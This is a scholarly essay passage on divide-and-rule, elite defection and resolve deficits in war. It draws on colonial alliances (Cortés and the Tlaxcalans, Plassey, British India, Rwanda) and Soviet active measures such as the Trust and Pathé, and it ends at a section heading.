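# Divide-and-Rule and Elite Defection as Alternatives to Mass Persuasion

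## Why strong actors fail, and whom they would need to persuade

Divide-and-rule means gaining or keeping power by preventing opponents from acting together. Elite defection occurs when people who hold office, command or money within a regime or coalition stop supporting it. Foreign powers and domestic rivals try to bring about both. Part of the attraction is that winning over a few officers or party leaders looks easier than winning over a nation.

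Persuasion often most tempts actors that seem strong enough not to need it. Governments sometimes lose to opponents with worse weapons and less money. A common diagnosis is that they lacked resolve, the willingness to make sacrifices in order to win. An actor has a resolve deficit if it could win but won't make the sacrifices required, while its opponent will. One remedy is mass persuasion, changing the opinions or behaviour of a large part of a population. Another is targeted persuasion, changing the minds of a small number of people whose choices decide the outcome. How promising either remedy is depends on why strong actors fail, and scholars disagree about that.

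### Power over what, and over whom

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the American political scientist David Baldwin named the puzzle "the paradox of unrealized power". His examples included the American defeat in Vietnam, the Arab states' defiance of the United States, and tiny Israel's influence on American foreign policy. He defined power as A getting B to do something B would not otherwise do.

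The paradox has two possible explanations. The strong actor may have lacked the skill or will to use its resources, or it may have had the wrong resources for the job. Baldwin preferred the second explanation, in which, in his words, "he had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker." He argued that a claim about power means little until it specifies scope (what B is supposed to do) and domain (who B is). Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they do nothing to free a captured ship at short notice, and threatening voters with them would not win an election for mayor of New Haven. Money buys almost anything on sale, but political resources are hard to convert from one use to another, which Baldwin called low fungibility.

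One of his targets was Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who had scored forty nations with the formula (C + E + M) × (S + W). The first bracket adds population and territory (C), economic capability (E) and military capability (M); the second adds strategic purpose (S) and will (W). The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Will is part of the multiplier, but the score doesn't depend on what the will is for or whom the country hopes to influence.

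Baldwin objected to "lack of will" as an explanation for defeat because an analyst can always say afterwards that the loser did not want victory enough. His remedy was to include the likelihood of sufficient commitment in any estimate made beforehand. The same objection applies to resolve deficits, which explain a defeat only if someone could have said in advance who would have one.

### Where resolve comes from

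*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Andrew Mack, 1975) tried to explain why strong powers lose to weaker opponents. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. It lost the territory in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops in the field, and an American force of 500,000 later withdrew from Vietnam. The insurgents could not invade France or the United States, so they could not defeat either one militarily. Mack thought this explained the result, because the war was total for the insurgents, who faced occupation, but limited for the outside power, whose survival was not threatened.

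A government has to weigh a limited war against everything else it wants to do. If the war ends quickly, it meets little opposition. If it drags on, taxes rise, conscripts die, and groups at home that gain nothing from victory begin to question the sacrifice. The dispute then becomes a further burden because it crowds out other government business. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam amounted to less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population, so the limit on sending more was political. France won the Battle of Algiers, destroying the independence movement's network in the city, but still gave up the war within four years.

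Mack insisted that the leaders who gave way had not changed their minds. "They concede because they have no choice," he wrote. Rising costs had shifted the balance of political forces around them. This is a reason for caution about any theory of persuasion, mass or targeted, because in his cases argument mattered mainly after costs had risen.

Mack also thought closed regimes were less vulnerable than democracies but not immune, since their disputes over resources take place inside the ruling elite. In Portugal, his example, the public could not march against the African wars, but the elite had split between believers in a Portuguese Africa and younger technocrats who wanted closer ties with the European Community. After he finished the article, a coup in the spring of 1974 brought General Spínola to power, and Mack added a note that the new government no longer insisted on keeping the overseas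 territories. The people who broke with the policy were insiders, though a single case is weak evidence.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, accepted that strong states are politically vulnerable but rejected Mack's account of when this matters, for three reasons. First, strong states often care greatly about distant wars. Britain fought in South Africa because it believed the route to India, and so the empire, depended on the Cape. Second, Mack's theory does not explain why some unequal wars end in months and others last for years. Third, if relative power determines relative resolve, the weak should win at a roughly constant rate, but they have won increasingly often over time.

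Arreguín-Toft proposed that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one attacks the enemy's will, and takes the form of guerrilla warfare when the weak side uses it, or of what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, when the strong side does. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage. When the approaches differ, the war drags on, giving impatience at home time to undermine the strong side. He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side's power, measured by population and armed forces, was at least five times the other's.

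| | Same approach | Opposite approach |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | Strong side in 76% | Weak side in 63% |
| Average length | 2.69 years | 4.86 years |

Overall, the weak side won nearly 30 per cent of these wars. The pattern is strong enough to take seriously, though the coding is rough. Arreguín-Toft gave each war a single label, even Vietnam, where he counted four different contests and judged that the United States had won two. His explanation for the growing success of the weak relies on opposite-approach wars becoming more common, and in the latest period, 1950 to 1998, they made up eight of thirty-six wars (22.2 per cent).

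Mack and Arreguín-Toft both hold that the strong side withdraws because people at home will no longer bear the burden of the war. They differ on whether this can be predicted. Mack thought it could be, from the balance of forces before the war began, but Arreguín-Toft's evidence suggests that it can't, and that a lack of resolve may not show until late in a war.

The strong side's aim also matters. In *War Aims and War Outcomes*, Patricia Sullivan (2007) argued that the weight of resolve relative to military strength varies with the objective, and that strong states are more likely to underestimate what victory will require where resolve weighs more. According to *Patricia L. Sullivan*, the Scholars Strategy Network's profile of her research, 75 per cent of major-power interventions succeeded where "brute force" could attain the objective, and they lasted 15 months on average. Where success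 depended on the target's compliance, fewer than half succeeded, and the average length was 36 months. This finding is close to Baldwin's point about scope. Persuasion enters the subject because compliance is a choice that somebody on the other side has to make.

### Three ways to close a resolve deficit

According to the Scholars Strategy Network summary of Sullivan's work, powerful states stop fighting when they decide that victory will cost more than they are willing to bear. If C is the cost of victory and W is the most the strong actor will bear, a resolve deficit exists when C is greater than W and the opponent is still prepared to go on. The strong actor can close this deficit by raising W. It can also lower C by weakening the opponent's resolve, so that the opponent gives up sooner. Or it can lower C without changing the opponent's resolve, by choosing a narrower aim or a better-matched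 strategy, or by facing fewer opponents at once.

Both kinds of persuasion can contribute to each, but they address different people.

| | Mass persuasion | Targeted persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one's own willingness to pay | The home public | Legislators, advisers and commanders who could end the effort |
| Lower the opponent's | The population that supports the fight | The leaders who decide whether it continues |
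| Reduce the price of winning | Bystanders whose help or neutrality matters | A faction or commander who might stand aside or change sides |

Divide-and-rule belongs mostly in the bottom row. It need not make anyone less determined; it leaves determined people unable to combine.

The wars that Mack and Arreguín-Toft studied offer some evidence on each row, little of it encouraging. On the first row, Arreguín-Toft advised American leaders to prepare the public for long wars even against weak opponents. The French strategist Roger Trinquier went further and wanted to remake all of society at home so that it would not desert the troops, a plan Mack found logical but politically absurd. On the second row, the United States bombed North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968 to break its willingness to support the guerrillas in the South. The historian Stanley Karnow, whom Arreguín-Toft quotes, concluded that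 the raids rekindled nationalist zeal, even among people who may have disliked Communist rule. France tried concessions in Algeria, but by the time it offered them, the demands had grown.

For the third row, Arreguín-Toft reports in a footnote that a conciliation or war-termination strategy affected the outcome of eight conflicts, about 4 per cent of his total. Conciliation here covers bribes, amnesties, power-sharing and political reform. He does not count how often such strategies were tried, so the figure is not a success rate. His data also exclude any bargain that prevented a war, because they include only conflicts averaging at least 1,000 battle deaths a year.

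### Persuasion, bribery, threat and deception

Baldwin's definition of power covers any means by which A changes what B does, which is too broad for judging whether persuasion works. Persuasion in the strict sense gives people reasons or evidence that they can weigh for themselves. Bribery rewards them for acting differently and threats punish them for refusing, but neither needs to change what they think of the cause. Deception does change beliefs, but it does so by using claims the deceiver knows are false or by hiding who is speaking and why.

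Promises, deceptions and threats fail in different ways. A bribe or an offer of amnesty is a promise, and it has a commitment problem if the person who makes it will later gain by breaking it. A deception may fail if it is discovered. A threat depends on what the target fears; Baldwin observed that threatening a masochist with a beating does not work. Honest argument avoids some of these problems, but it works only if the listener's interests leave room for being convinced.

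In practice, arguments, bribes and threats are often combined. An officer may hear in one conversation that his side is losing, that he will keep his rank if he defects, and that he will be tried if he does not. The first of these is an argument, and it may be a lie. The same mixture occurs across whole wars. Arreguín-Toft uses the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, in which Russia conquered the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, as one of his examples of conciliation. It is also his main illustration of barbarism, which included felling Chechnya's forests and using heavy artillery against the mountain strongholds. Such a case cannot show how much the offers would have achieved without the force. For the same reason, a defection that followed a payment is poor evidence that argument can change people's allegiance.

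### Why a few people can decide

Every ruler depends on other people to collect taxes, guard the palace and pass on orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or leave. According to Mack, mutinies and desertion in the last years of the Vietnam War led some senior American officers to want to get out before the army's morale collapsed completely.

Elected leaders depend on insiders too, perhaps more than on voters. In *The Insiders' Game*, Elizabeth Saunders (2024) notes that Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon in Vietnam, and Barack Obama in Afghanistan, continued or escalated wars despite strong or rising public opposition. She argues that elites are the main constraint on such decisions, and concentrates on three groups: presidential advisers, legislators and military officials. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Elizabeth Saunders on How Democracies Wage War and Make Peace* (2024), she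 questioned the habit of contrasting autocratic elites with democratic voters, as if democracies had no elites. Her argument is in tension with the usual account of Vietnam, in which an angry public forced the withdrawal. They can both be partly right, since public anger may reach a president through the legislators who fear it. But if Saunders is right that elites are the main constraint, a campaign to persuade a whole electorate is an indirect way to influence decisions about war.

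A pivotal actor is a person or faction whose switch would change the outcome, given what the others do. Suppose a junta of nine decides by majority, so the ruler needs q = 5 supporters, and he has s. He loses his majority once s − q + 1 of them defect. If he has exactly five supporters, one defection is enough, so each of the five is pivotal. With eight, it takes four defections, and no single member is pivotal. Real juntas do not simply count votes, and a general whose troops hold the capital may have more power than all the other members combined.

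The larger majority also creates a coordination problem. Four of the eight may privately want the ruler gone, but each will act only if enough of the others do, and whoever speaks first may be alone. A ruler who keeps them apart is using divide-and-rule on his own side. Theorists later modelled this situation formally. An outsider who wants the four to act has to change what each expects the others to do, and changing their individual opinions is not enough.

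Outsiders face a further handicap because, as Mack found, occupation and repression tended to unite groups that had been at odds. In Algeria, French force mobilised the masses, which the militants had not managed to do themselves. Mack named Malaya as the exception, where a deep cleavage already divided the Chinese insurgents from the Malays. Arreguín-Toft also says the Malayan Emergency was among the conflicts that ended through conciliation. Malaya is only one case, but it suggests that outsiders may do better at using an existing split than at creating one.

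The small size of a pivotal group is an advantage to an actor trying to influence it, but doesn't guarantee that its members can be won over. The question is whether an actor unwilling to make the sacrifices that victory requires can do better by dividing its opponents, or by gaining the support of the few people whose choices decide the outcome, than by persuading a whole population, and whether AI changes the answer.

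## Colonial conquest and rule through local allies, 1519–1947

European empires rarely had enough soldiers to conquer the populations they came to rule, or to hold them down afterwards. Local allies did much of the fighting and most of the governing. Mexico and Bengal best show how such alliances began, because the men who made them recorded the numbers involved and, in Bengal, the terms. But these men were writing to superiors they needed to impress, so their letters are better evidence of what they offered than of why others accepted.

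### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

In 1519 the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, an island city where Mexico City now stands, dominated central Mexico and took tribute from dozens of subject towns. Their territory surrounded the confederation of Tlaxcala, an enemy they had not conquered. Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast that spring. The Totonacs who lived there resented paying tribute and were the first to side with him. According to his report to the king, in the American Historical Association's *Cortes Defends His Expedition*, he left the Totonac city of Cempoala on 16 August with 300 infantry and 15 horses. Another 150 men stayed behind to finish a fort at Vera Cruz.

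The Tlaxcalans attacked Cortés, apparently taking the Spaniards and their Totonac companions for vassals of the Mexica. In his *Letter to King Charles I*, Cortés admitted that all his men were afraid, being so deep in the country with no hope of help. But the Spaniards held out, and the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl then came to their camp with about fifty leading men to ask for friendship. He also spoke for Maxixcatzin, whom Cortés took to be the most important lord in the province. In Cortés's account, which Fitch (2004) reproduces in *Cortes Meets Xicotencatl Tlaxcala Chief*, the visitors said they had tried their utmost against him, by day and by night. The Tlaxcalans tested the Spaniards before joining them, and a force they could have beaten would have been no use against the Mexica.

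No written treaty survives, and it is uncertain what Cortés promised in return. He described the agreement as submission to the Spanish Crown. Tlaxcalan nobles later maintained that he had promised them freedom from tribute and a share of the spoils.

The alliance nearly ended a year later. Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan as a guest and taken its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Mexica drove him out, killing or capturing some 800 to 1,200 Spaniards and about 4,000 Tlaxcalans. The survivors fought their way east and crossed into Tlaxcala on 8 July. *Xicotencatl and Other Tlaxcalan Leaders Promise to Help Spaniards* (Fitch 2004) includes Cortés's report that the people of the first town received them well.

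The Spaniards had just lost most of their army, and Tlaxcala could have destroyed the rest. The Spaniards and the Mexica both sought the support of the same small group of Tlaxcalan lords. Mexica envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards, which the younger Xicotencatl favoured, but Maxixcatzin persuaded the council to reject it. Accepting would have meant trusting a neighbour that had fought and blockaded the Tlaxcalans for generations, which probably mattered more than anything Cortés could say.

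The siege of Tenochtitlan lasted from 26 May to 13 August 1521. Cortés had 900 to 1,300 Spanish foot soldiers, 86 cavalry, 16 cannon and 13 small warships built for the lake. Estimates of his native allies run from 50,000 to 200,000, so even at the lowest estimate they outnumbered the Spaniards by more than thirty to one. They came from Tlaxcala and other towns, and from a faction in Texcoco, one of the three cities that had founded the Aztec empire, where a prince had quarrelled with his brothers over the succession. The alliance does not fully explain the city's fall, because smallpox, which also killed the Tlaxcalan ruler Maxixcatzin, had weakened the city.

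Cortés used his allies' hostility toward the Mexica but did not fully control it. When the starving inhabitants came out at the end of the siege, he stationed Spaniards in the streets to stop his allies from killing them, according to the American Historical Association's *Cortes Begs Mexicas to Surrender*. Tlaxcala was also divided. The younger Xicotencatl left the army before the siege, and Cortés had him hanged. Tlaxcala still did better than most cities under Spanish rule. It kept its own government, and the Crown did not assign its people to individual Spanish lords, though they had to pay the Crown tribute in maize.

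### Plassey, June 1757

In Bengal, the English East India Company used a split inside the ruler's court. Bengal was a rich province of the Mughal Empire whose governor, the nawab, was independent in practice. The Company traded there from a fortified settlement at Calcutta, which a new nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured in June 1756. Colonel Robert Clive brought troops from Madras, retook the town and in February 1757 made the nawab sign a treaty restoring the Company's privileges.

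*The Making of British India*, Ramsay Muir's 1915 document collection, includes the letters of the next few months. In late April Mir Jafar, the paymaster of the nawab's army, sent word to the Company's agent near the capital that most of the principal officers were tired of the nawab and would desert him if the Company supported them with troops. He asked what money and land the Company would want in return.

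The Company's committee in Calcutta decided to accept. It expected Siraj ud-Daulah to break the treaty as soon as the British warships left, and it believed he was inviting in the French. It also thought the officers would probably rebel anyway. If they succeeded without the Company, it would gain little, but if it joined them, it could set its terms. The committee gave these reasons to London three weeks after the victory, and they make the Company sound more passive than it was. Its council in Madras had sent Clive north with instructions to encourage discontent among the nawab's subjects.

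The Jagat Seths, Bengal's richest bankers, had been mistreated by the nawab and joined the plot. So did a merchant named Omichand, who then threatened to reveal it unless he received a huge share of the treasure. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a real one and a false one that included Omichand's share. Admiral Watson would not sign the false treaty, so someone else added Watson's name.

The genuine treaty set out what Mir Jafar would pay once he was nawab. The Gazette, the British government's official newspaper, printed it in translation. A lakh is 100,000 rupees.

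| To whom | Lakhs of rupees |
|---|---|
| The Company, for its losses and military costs | 100 |
| English inhabitants of Calcutta | 50 |
| Hindu, Muslim and other inhabitants | 20 |
| Armenian inhabitants | 7 |

This came to about £2.2 million at The Gazette's rate of £12,500 to the lakh. A further 50 lakhs went to the squadron and the troops. Mir Jafar also promised to keep the French out of Bengal, to hand over land around Calcutta, to build no new forts on the lower river and to pay for English troops whenever he called on them. The Company gave him an army and a throne, and the money came from Bengal. The defector was therefore paying the outsider, although people often describe Plassey as a battle won by bribery.

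Clive marched with about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers in the Company's service) and eight cannon. He estimated that the nawab had 15,000 cavalry, 35,000 infantry and more than forty guns. Clive did not know whether the agreement would hold. The nawab had made peace with Mir Jafar and given him command of one flank. At a council of war on 21 June, thirteen of twenty officers, including Clive, voted against attacking at once, but Clive changed his mind within hours.

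On 23 June the nawab's guns fired on the Company's troops, who sheltered behind the mud banks of a mango grove. Mir Jafar and two other conspirators commanded most of the nawab's army. Perhaps 12,000 men served under loyal commanders. Clive saw a large body of troops hovering on his right and had his guns fire on it to keep it at a distance. He wrote afterwards that these were "our friends", who had given no signal. Around midday a rainstorm soaked the nawab's gunpowder, and soon afterwards the loyal general Mir Madan led a charge and was killed by English fire. The frightened nawab begged Mir Jafar for help. Another conspirator advised the nawab to withdraw his men and leave for the capital, and he took the advice. Clive's troops then stormed the camp. Clive counted 22 dead and 50 wounded on his own side, and put the enemy's dead at about 500.

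At Plassey, Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting rather than attack the nawab, his master. That was enough for Clive and much safer for Mir Jafar, who could still have claimed to be loyal if Clive had lost. In his dispatch, Clive gave most of the credit to the grove and the artillery, and the Company's troops did have to beat a force about four times their size. But they would hardly have been there without the conspiracy, since most of their officers had wanted to wait even with it.

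### What became of Mir Jafar

A week after the battle, Clive assured the new court that the Company would not interfere in the government and would go back to its trade. This soon became impossible because the treasury held about 150 lakhs, less than Mir Jafar owed under the treaty. The head of the banking house, acting as a "mutual friend", arranged for him to pay half immediately and the rest over three years. Mir Jafar also made personal gifts to the Company's officers, which a parliamentary committee in 1772 put at about £1,250,000, including £234,000 to Clive.

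In January 1759, eighteen months after the promise not to interfere, Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war, that the nawab would probably stay loyal "while he has no other support". If the nawab or his son became troublesome, Clive wrote, 2,000 European soldiers would allow the Company to take the sovereignty.

Mir Jafar could not pay his own army, and relying on the Company's troops against invaders put him further in debt. The Company's employees used its customs passes to trade duty-free inside Bengal, ruining local merchants and shrinking his revenue. Muir, writing a century and a half later, judged that no native government could have succeeded in those conditions. John Holwell, the acting governor in 1760, accused Mir Jafar of murdering ministers friendly to the English and negotiating secretly with the Dutch. In September 1760 the Company made a treaty with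 Mir Jafar's son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who gave up the revenues of three districts to pay for its troops. Mir Jafar lost the throne the next month.

Mir Jafar became nawab again in 1763, but only because Mir Kasim had proved too independent. To end the disputes over the passes, Mir Kasim had abolished internal duties for everyone. This took away the English traders' advantage, and the quarrel led to war. Mir Jafar had been pivotal for one day in June 1757, but afterwards he had little left that the Company needed from him in particular. Outsiders often break their promises to defectors partly for this reason.

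### Keeping the subjects apart

After a conquest the colonial power had to stop its subjects, and its own allies, from uniting against it. In India it did this partly by leaving many rulers in place. Iyer and Weir (2024) write in *The Colonial Legacy in India* that the princes ran their internal affairs, but that the British controlled their foreign policy, limited the size of their armies and restricted when and how they could communicate with one another. A prince who disliked British rule therefore could not easily find out how many others did. There were about 680 of these princely states in 1910, covering 45 per cent of the subcontinent and holding 23 per cent of its people.

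The arrangement had nearly broken down in the 1850s. Lord Dalhousie, Governor-General from 1848 to 1856, annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir, although earlier administrators had often recognised adopted heirs. This policy, known as "lapse", gave childless princes reason to think that loyalty would not save their states. In 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and Hindus and Muslims among them rallied to the old Mughal emperor in Delhi. Many princes nevertheless sent troops and equipment to the British. Sikhs from Punjab, which the Bengal army had helped to conquer less than ten years before, also fought for the British. To keep its allies, Britain renounced further annexation in Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858, and the Crown guaranteed that it would recognise adopted heirs.

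The old Bengal army had drawn heavily on high-caste men from one region, who could spread a grievance quickly among themselves. In 1859 an official commission recommended mixing men of different peoples and castes within regiments. Later the army preferred to put each community in its own company or regiment, so officers could hope that discontent in one unit would not spread to others. It also recruited more and more from groups that British officers labelled "martial races", among them Sikhs, Punjabi Muslims and Gurkhas.

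The partition of Bengal in 1905 was the most open attempt to divide a population, and it went badly. Lord Curzon, the viceroy, split off a new eastern province with a Muslim majority. The official reason was that Bengal, with nearly 80 million people, was too large for one administration, which was true. But Herbert Risley, a senior official, had written in an internal note that one of the main aims was to split and weaken a solid body of opponents.

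Opponents of the partition became more united. Bengalis organised a boycott of British goods, especially cloth, which spread to other provinces and drew in students, shopkeepers and women who had taken no part in politics before. Some young men turned to assassination. In December 1911 George V announced in Delhi that Bengal would be reunited, though the government separated Bihar, Orissa and Assam from it and moved India's capital from Calcutta to Delhi.

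The campaign did not unite all Bengalis. Many eastern Muslims had welcomed a province in which they were the majority, and the boycott hurt poor Muslim traders and buyers who needed cheap imported cloth. The All-India Muslim League began in Dhaka, the eastern capital, in 1906. The partition thus united the people Curzon's officials most wanted to weaken, but it also widened the divide between them and many of their Muslim neighbours. In 1947, when the British left, most legislators from the Hindu-majority districts voted to divide Bengal again.

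Separate electorates worked more slowly. In 1906 a delegation of Muslim notables led by the Aga Khan asked the viceroy for separate Muslim representation. How much British officials encouraged the request remains disputed. The Indian Councils Act of 1909 reserved seats for which only Muslims could vote. Candidates for these seats did not need Hindu votes, so they had little reason to moderate positions that might offend Hindus. Even so, in 1916 the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, accepted separate electorates in a pact with the Muslim League, and the two jointly demanded self-government. Politicians on both sides continued to compete within these electorates until British rule ended.

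Belgium, which took Rwanda from Germany during the First World War, ruled through the Tutsi king and his chiefs. Tutsi, Hutu and Twa shared a language and lived side by side. The words Tutsi and Hutu marked differences of descent, cattle ownership and closeness to the court, and families could sometimes move from one group to the other. The Belgians believed the groups were separate races. In the late 1920s they removed most of the remaining Hutu chiefs, and in the 1930s they registered the population and issued identity cards naming each person's group, which children inherited from their fathers.

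This made the Tutsi elite dependent on Belgium and gave the Hutu majority a grievance against that elite. When Tutsi leaders began to demand independence in the 1950s, Belgian officials switched their support to Hutu politicians, and an uprising that began in 1959 drove out much of the old ruling group. The identity cards remained in use after Belgian rule ended, and killers at roadblocks used them to pick out Tutsi during the 1994 genocide.

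### Created, hardened or exploited

Rwanda is a strong case for the view that colonial rulers hardened divisions. Hutu and Tutsi were old groups, and a Rwandan king had already imposed heavier labour duties on Hutu farmers in the late nineteenth century, but it was colonial rulers who gave everyone a document that fixed their category for life. The dispute is harder to settle for India. Many scholars hold that the British constructed modern Hindu and Muslim identities, partly through the census of 1871, and then set the communities against each other.

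In *British Rule and Hindu-Muslim Riots in India* (2018), the political scientist Ajay Verghese raised three objections to the claim that the British increased religious conflict. First, such conflict is older than British rule. In the fourteenth century, the traveller Ibn Battuta reported frequent fighting between Muslims and Hindus in the southern port of Mangalore. Second, the growth of violence in the nineteenth century coincided with religious revivals and with the growth of towns, where rival processions had to share the same streets. Third, people who make this claim have to specify what they are comparing British rule with.

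In *The Colonial Origins of Ethnic Violence in India*, Verghese compared former British provinces with former princely states, using five case studies and an analysis of 589 districts. One pair was Jaipur, formerly ruled by a prince, and neighbouring Ajmer, formerly ruled by the British, which are similar in language, geography, religion and caste. When Hindu activists destroyed a mosque in Ayodhya in 1992, Jaipur had riots and Ajmer stayed calm. When a conflict over caste quotas broke out in 2008, the riots were in Ajmer and Jaipur stayed calm. Across India, Verghese found more caste and tribal violence in the former British provinces and more religious conflict in the former princely states.

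His explanation is that the British saw the rising of 1857 as religious and afterwards organised their provinces around caste and tribe. The princes sought religious legitimacy and, as The Wire's *Looking Back at the Colonial Origins of Communal and Caste Conflict* summarises the argument, discriminated by religion in their administrations. In each case, the favoured division cut across the other and somewhat reduced conflict along it. On this account, the rulers chose which of several existing divisions would shape access to jobs and the grievances that people held.

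The princely states are an imperfect control group, though. The British protected the princes' thrones and controlled their foreign relations, so the states do not show what India would have been like without colonial rule. A comparison between districts also cannot measure the effect of a policy that affected the whole country. Verghese himself concedes that separate electorates "undoubtedly promoted Hindu-Muslim violence".

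Another difficulty is that the British chose the better farmland to annex. The economist Lakshmi Iyer addressed this in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), a study of schools, clinics and roads. In a simple comparison, districts under direct rule look about as well supplied as the others and have better harvests. To account for the choice of land, Iyer used Dalhousie's policy of lapse, under which the British annexed states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Such a death between 1848 and 1856 strongly predicted annexation and presumably had nothing to do with the soil. In this comparison, the advantage in harvests disappeared, and direct rule was associated with fewer middle schools, health centres and roads.

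The result depends on the assumption that a ruler's death without an heir affected later development only by causing annexation. Using census data from 2001 and 2011, Iyer and Weir found that the gap had closed, and they credit government programmes aimed at poorly served areas. Results for other outcomes are mixed. A study published by the Cato Institute (2021) used lights at night to measure growth and found that, after the reforms of 1991, annual growth was about 2 per cent lower in directly ruled areas. But several of the studies that Iyer and Weir review found more private investment, more cooperation among citizens or less caste inequality under direct rule.

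None of these economic studies measures division, but they point to a possible problem with comparisons such as Verghese's. If the British chose which districts to rule, differences in rioting today may reflect earlier differences between the districts as well as the effects of British rule. His matched pairs reduce this problem, but five case studies cannot remove it.

### What the successes had in common

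In Tlaxcala and Bengal, the conquerors exploited grievances that already existed. The Tlaxcalans already knew the Mexica were dangerous, and Siraj ud-Daulah had alienated his officers and bankers without the Company's help. Curzon's partition of Bengal tried to create a new division in a population that largely shared a language, and it gave many people on both sides a common grievance. A formal model by the political scientist Brenton Kenkel, which the blog Duck of Minerva summarised, leads to a similar conclusion, that conquerors gain by exploiting existing divisions but usually not by creating new ones.

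Cortés and the Company also relied on intermediaries to know whom to talk to. Cortés had a shipwrecked Spaniard who spoke Maya, and he had Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and Tlaxcala. The Company had traded in Bengal for generations. Mir Jafar's first message reached it through an Armenian merchant, and its agent lived close to the nawab's capital. Such intermediaries had their own interests, as Omichand showed.

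Knowledge and grievances were not enough without force, as the French found in southern India. In the late 1740s their governor, Joseph Dupleix, backed claimants in two disputed successions, and at first both won. The British then backed a rival in one of them, the Carnatic, and in 1751 Clive seized and held its capital with about 500 men. The British candidate ended up with the throne. Both companies had found local factions to support, but which faction was worth joining depended on the fighting.

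These cases probably make the method look more effective than it was. Conquerors wrote long letters about the intrigues that succeeded, while offers that loyal officers quietly refused often left no record. Even when the method worked, the outsider still had to fight, though against fewer people, and in Bengal the defector paid for the fighting.

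## Soviet and East German operations against parties and officials, 1921–1991

Cortés and Clive could back their allies with troops, but the Soviet Union was too weak in the 1920s to pursue its exiled enemies across Europe, and after 1945 it could not invade Western Europe without risking war with the United States. In both periods it used its intelligence services against its opponents, and later also used those of its allies, above all East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi.

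Soviet officers came to call this work active measures, meaning covert and semi-covert operations intended to influence events abroad. CRGN's *The Revival of Soviet “Active Measures” Through Digital Technology*, a research note from the French gendarmerie, reproduces a Soviet definition that covers both the foreign policy and the domestic affairs of target countries and lists among the aims "weakening the political, military, economic, and ideological positions of capitalism". This definition is broad enough to include both planting a rumour in an Indian newspaper and bribing a German deputy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the political scientist Thomas Rid traces the practice back to the Revolution of 1917.

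Some active measures targeted whole publics, while others targeted insiders, such as deputies, party leaders and exiled commanders, who could make decisions themselves. A Bundestag report on the West German parliament and the Stasi lists a manipulated vote of 1972 separately from the public campaigns against politicians. The results of approaching an insider are easier to check because the approach may lead to one particular vote or order. A public campaign can change policy only through voters, protesters or the press, who have many other reasons for what they do.

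### The Trust, 1921–1927

The Russian civil war drove more than a million people abroad, among them officers who hoped to fight again. In 1921 the Soviet secret police arrested and recruited Alexander Yakushev, a former imperial official with monarchist friends. They made him head of an invented resistance movement, the Monarchist Union of Central Russia, which posed as a Moscow credit association and became known as the Trust.

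Yakushev travelled to meet the exiles as the movement's envoy. He told them that the Soviet regime was decaying from within and that secret monarchists already held posts in the army and the administration. He said the exiles should wait, because raids from abroad would only expose these people. Genuine opponents inside Russia also contacted the Trust, and so identified themselves to the police.

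The exiles disagreed about whether the Trust was genuine. General Kutepov, who organised armed operations against the Soviets, cooperated with it and sent his agents through border crossings that the secret police controlled. General Wrangel, the last commander of the White armies, distrusted it. Sidney Reilly, a former British agent, crossed from Finland in 1925 to meet its supposed leaders, and the secret police shot him that November. A parallel operation had lured the anti-Bolshevik conspirator Boris Savinkov back to Russia in 1924.

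The Trust collapsed in April 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of its leading members, fled to Finland and exposed it. Less than two months later Kutepov's men bombed a Communist Party club in Leningrad, which suggests that the Trust had been holding them back. Kutepov had remained hostile to the Bolsheviks, but as in other coordination problems, changing what he believed other people were doing was enough to restrain him. The exiles might have lost even without the Trust, since they were already quarrelling over who should lead them and, without a foreign army behind them, posed little threat by the mid-1920s.

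### Fronts and agents of influence

A front organisation promotes a public cause while concealing who directs it. In the 1920s the Soviet government offered amnesties to its former enemies, and unions for the repatriation of Russians abroad encouraged exiles to accept. These unions appealed to people who were homesick and tired of the struggle, and drew them away from those who wanted to continue it. Many of the former officers who returned were shot or sent to labour camps. After the Second World War the World Peace Council, which depended on Soviet money, attracted scientists, writers and clergy who would never have joined a Communist party. The method worked only because most members of such bodies could be entirely sincere.

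An agent of influence is a person who uses their position to advance a foreign state's aims while concealing the connection. Such agents do not need to steal secrets, so courts have rarely convicted them. Pierre-Charles Pathé, a French publicist and the son of a film tycoon, was an exception. The Soviet Union paid him from 1961 until his arrest in 1979. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *DISINFORMATION. Truth is the best defense*, his newsletter *Synthesis* went to 70 per cent of deputies in the French lower house, 47 per cent of senators, and several dozen journalists and ambassadors. It attacked the United States as a "police democracy" and praised East Germany's economy. In 1980 a French court sentenced him to five years in prison.

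These figures show who received the newsletter, but not who read it or changed their mind, and The Christian Science Monitor found Pathé's effect "very hard to pin down". Many French intellectuals and Gaullists already disliked American power, so he may have told his readers little they didn't already believe. Later events easily outweighed whatever he achieved. The share of French people who believed that the Soviet Union sincerely wanted peace fell from 58 per cent in 1975 to 24 per cent after the invasion of Afghanistan. Pathé reached hundreds of insiders, but he didn't need any of them to take a specific action at a specific time.

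### The vote of 27 April 1972

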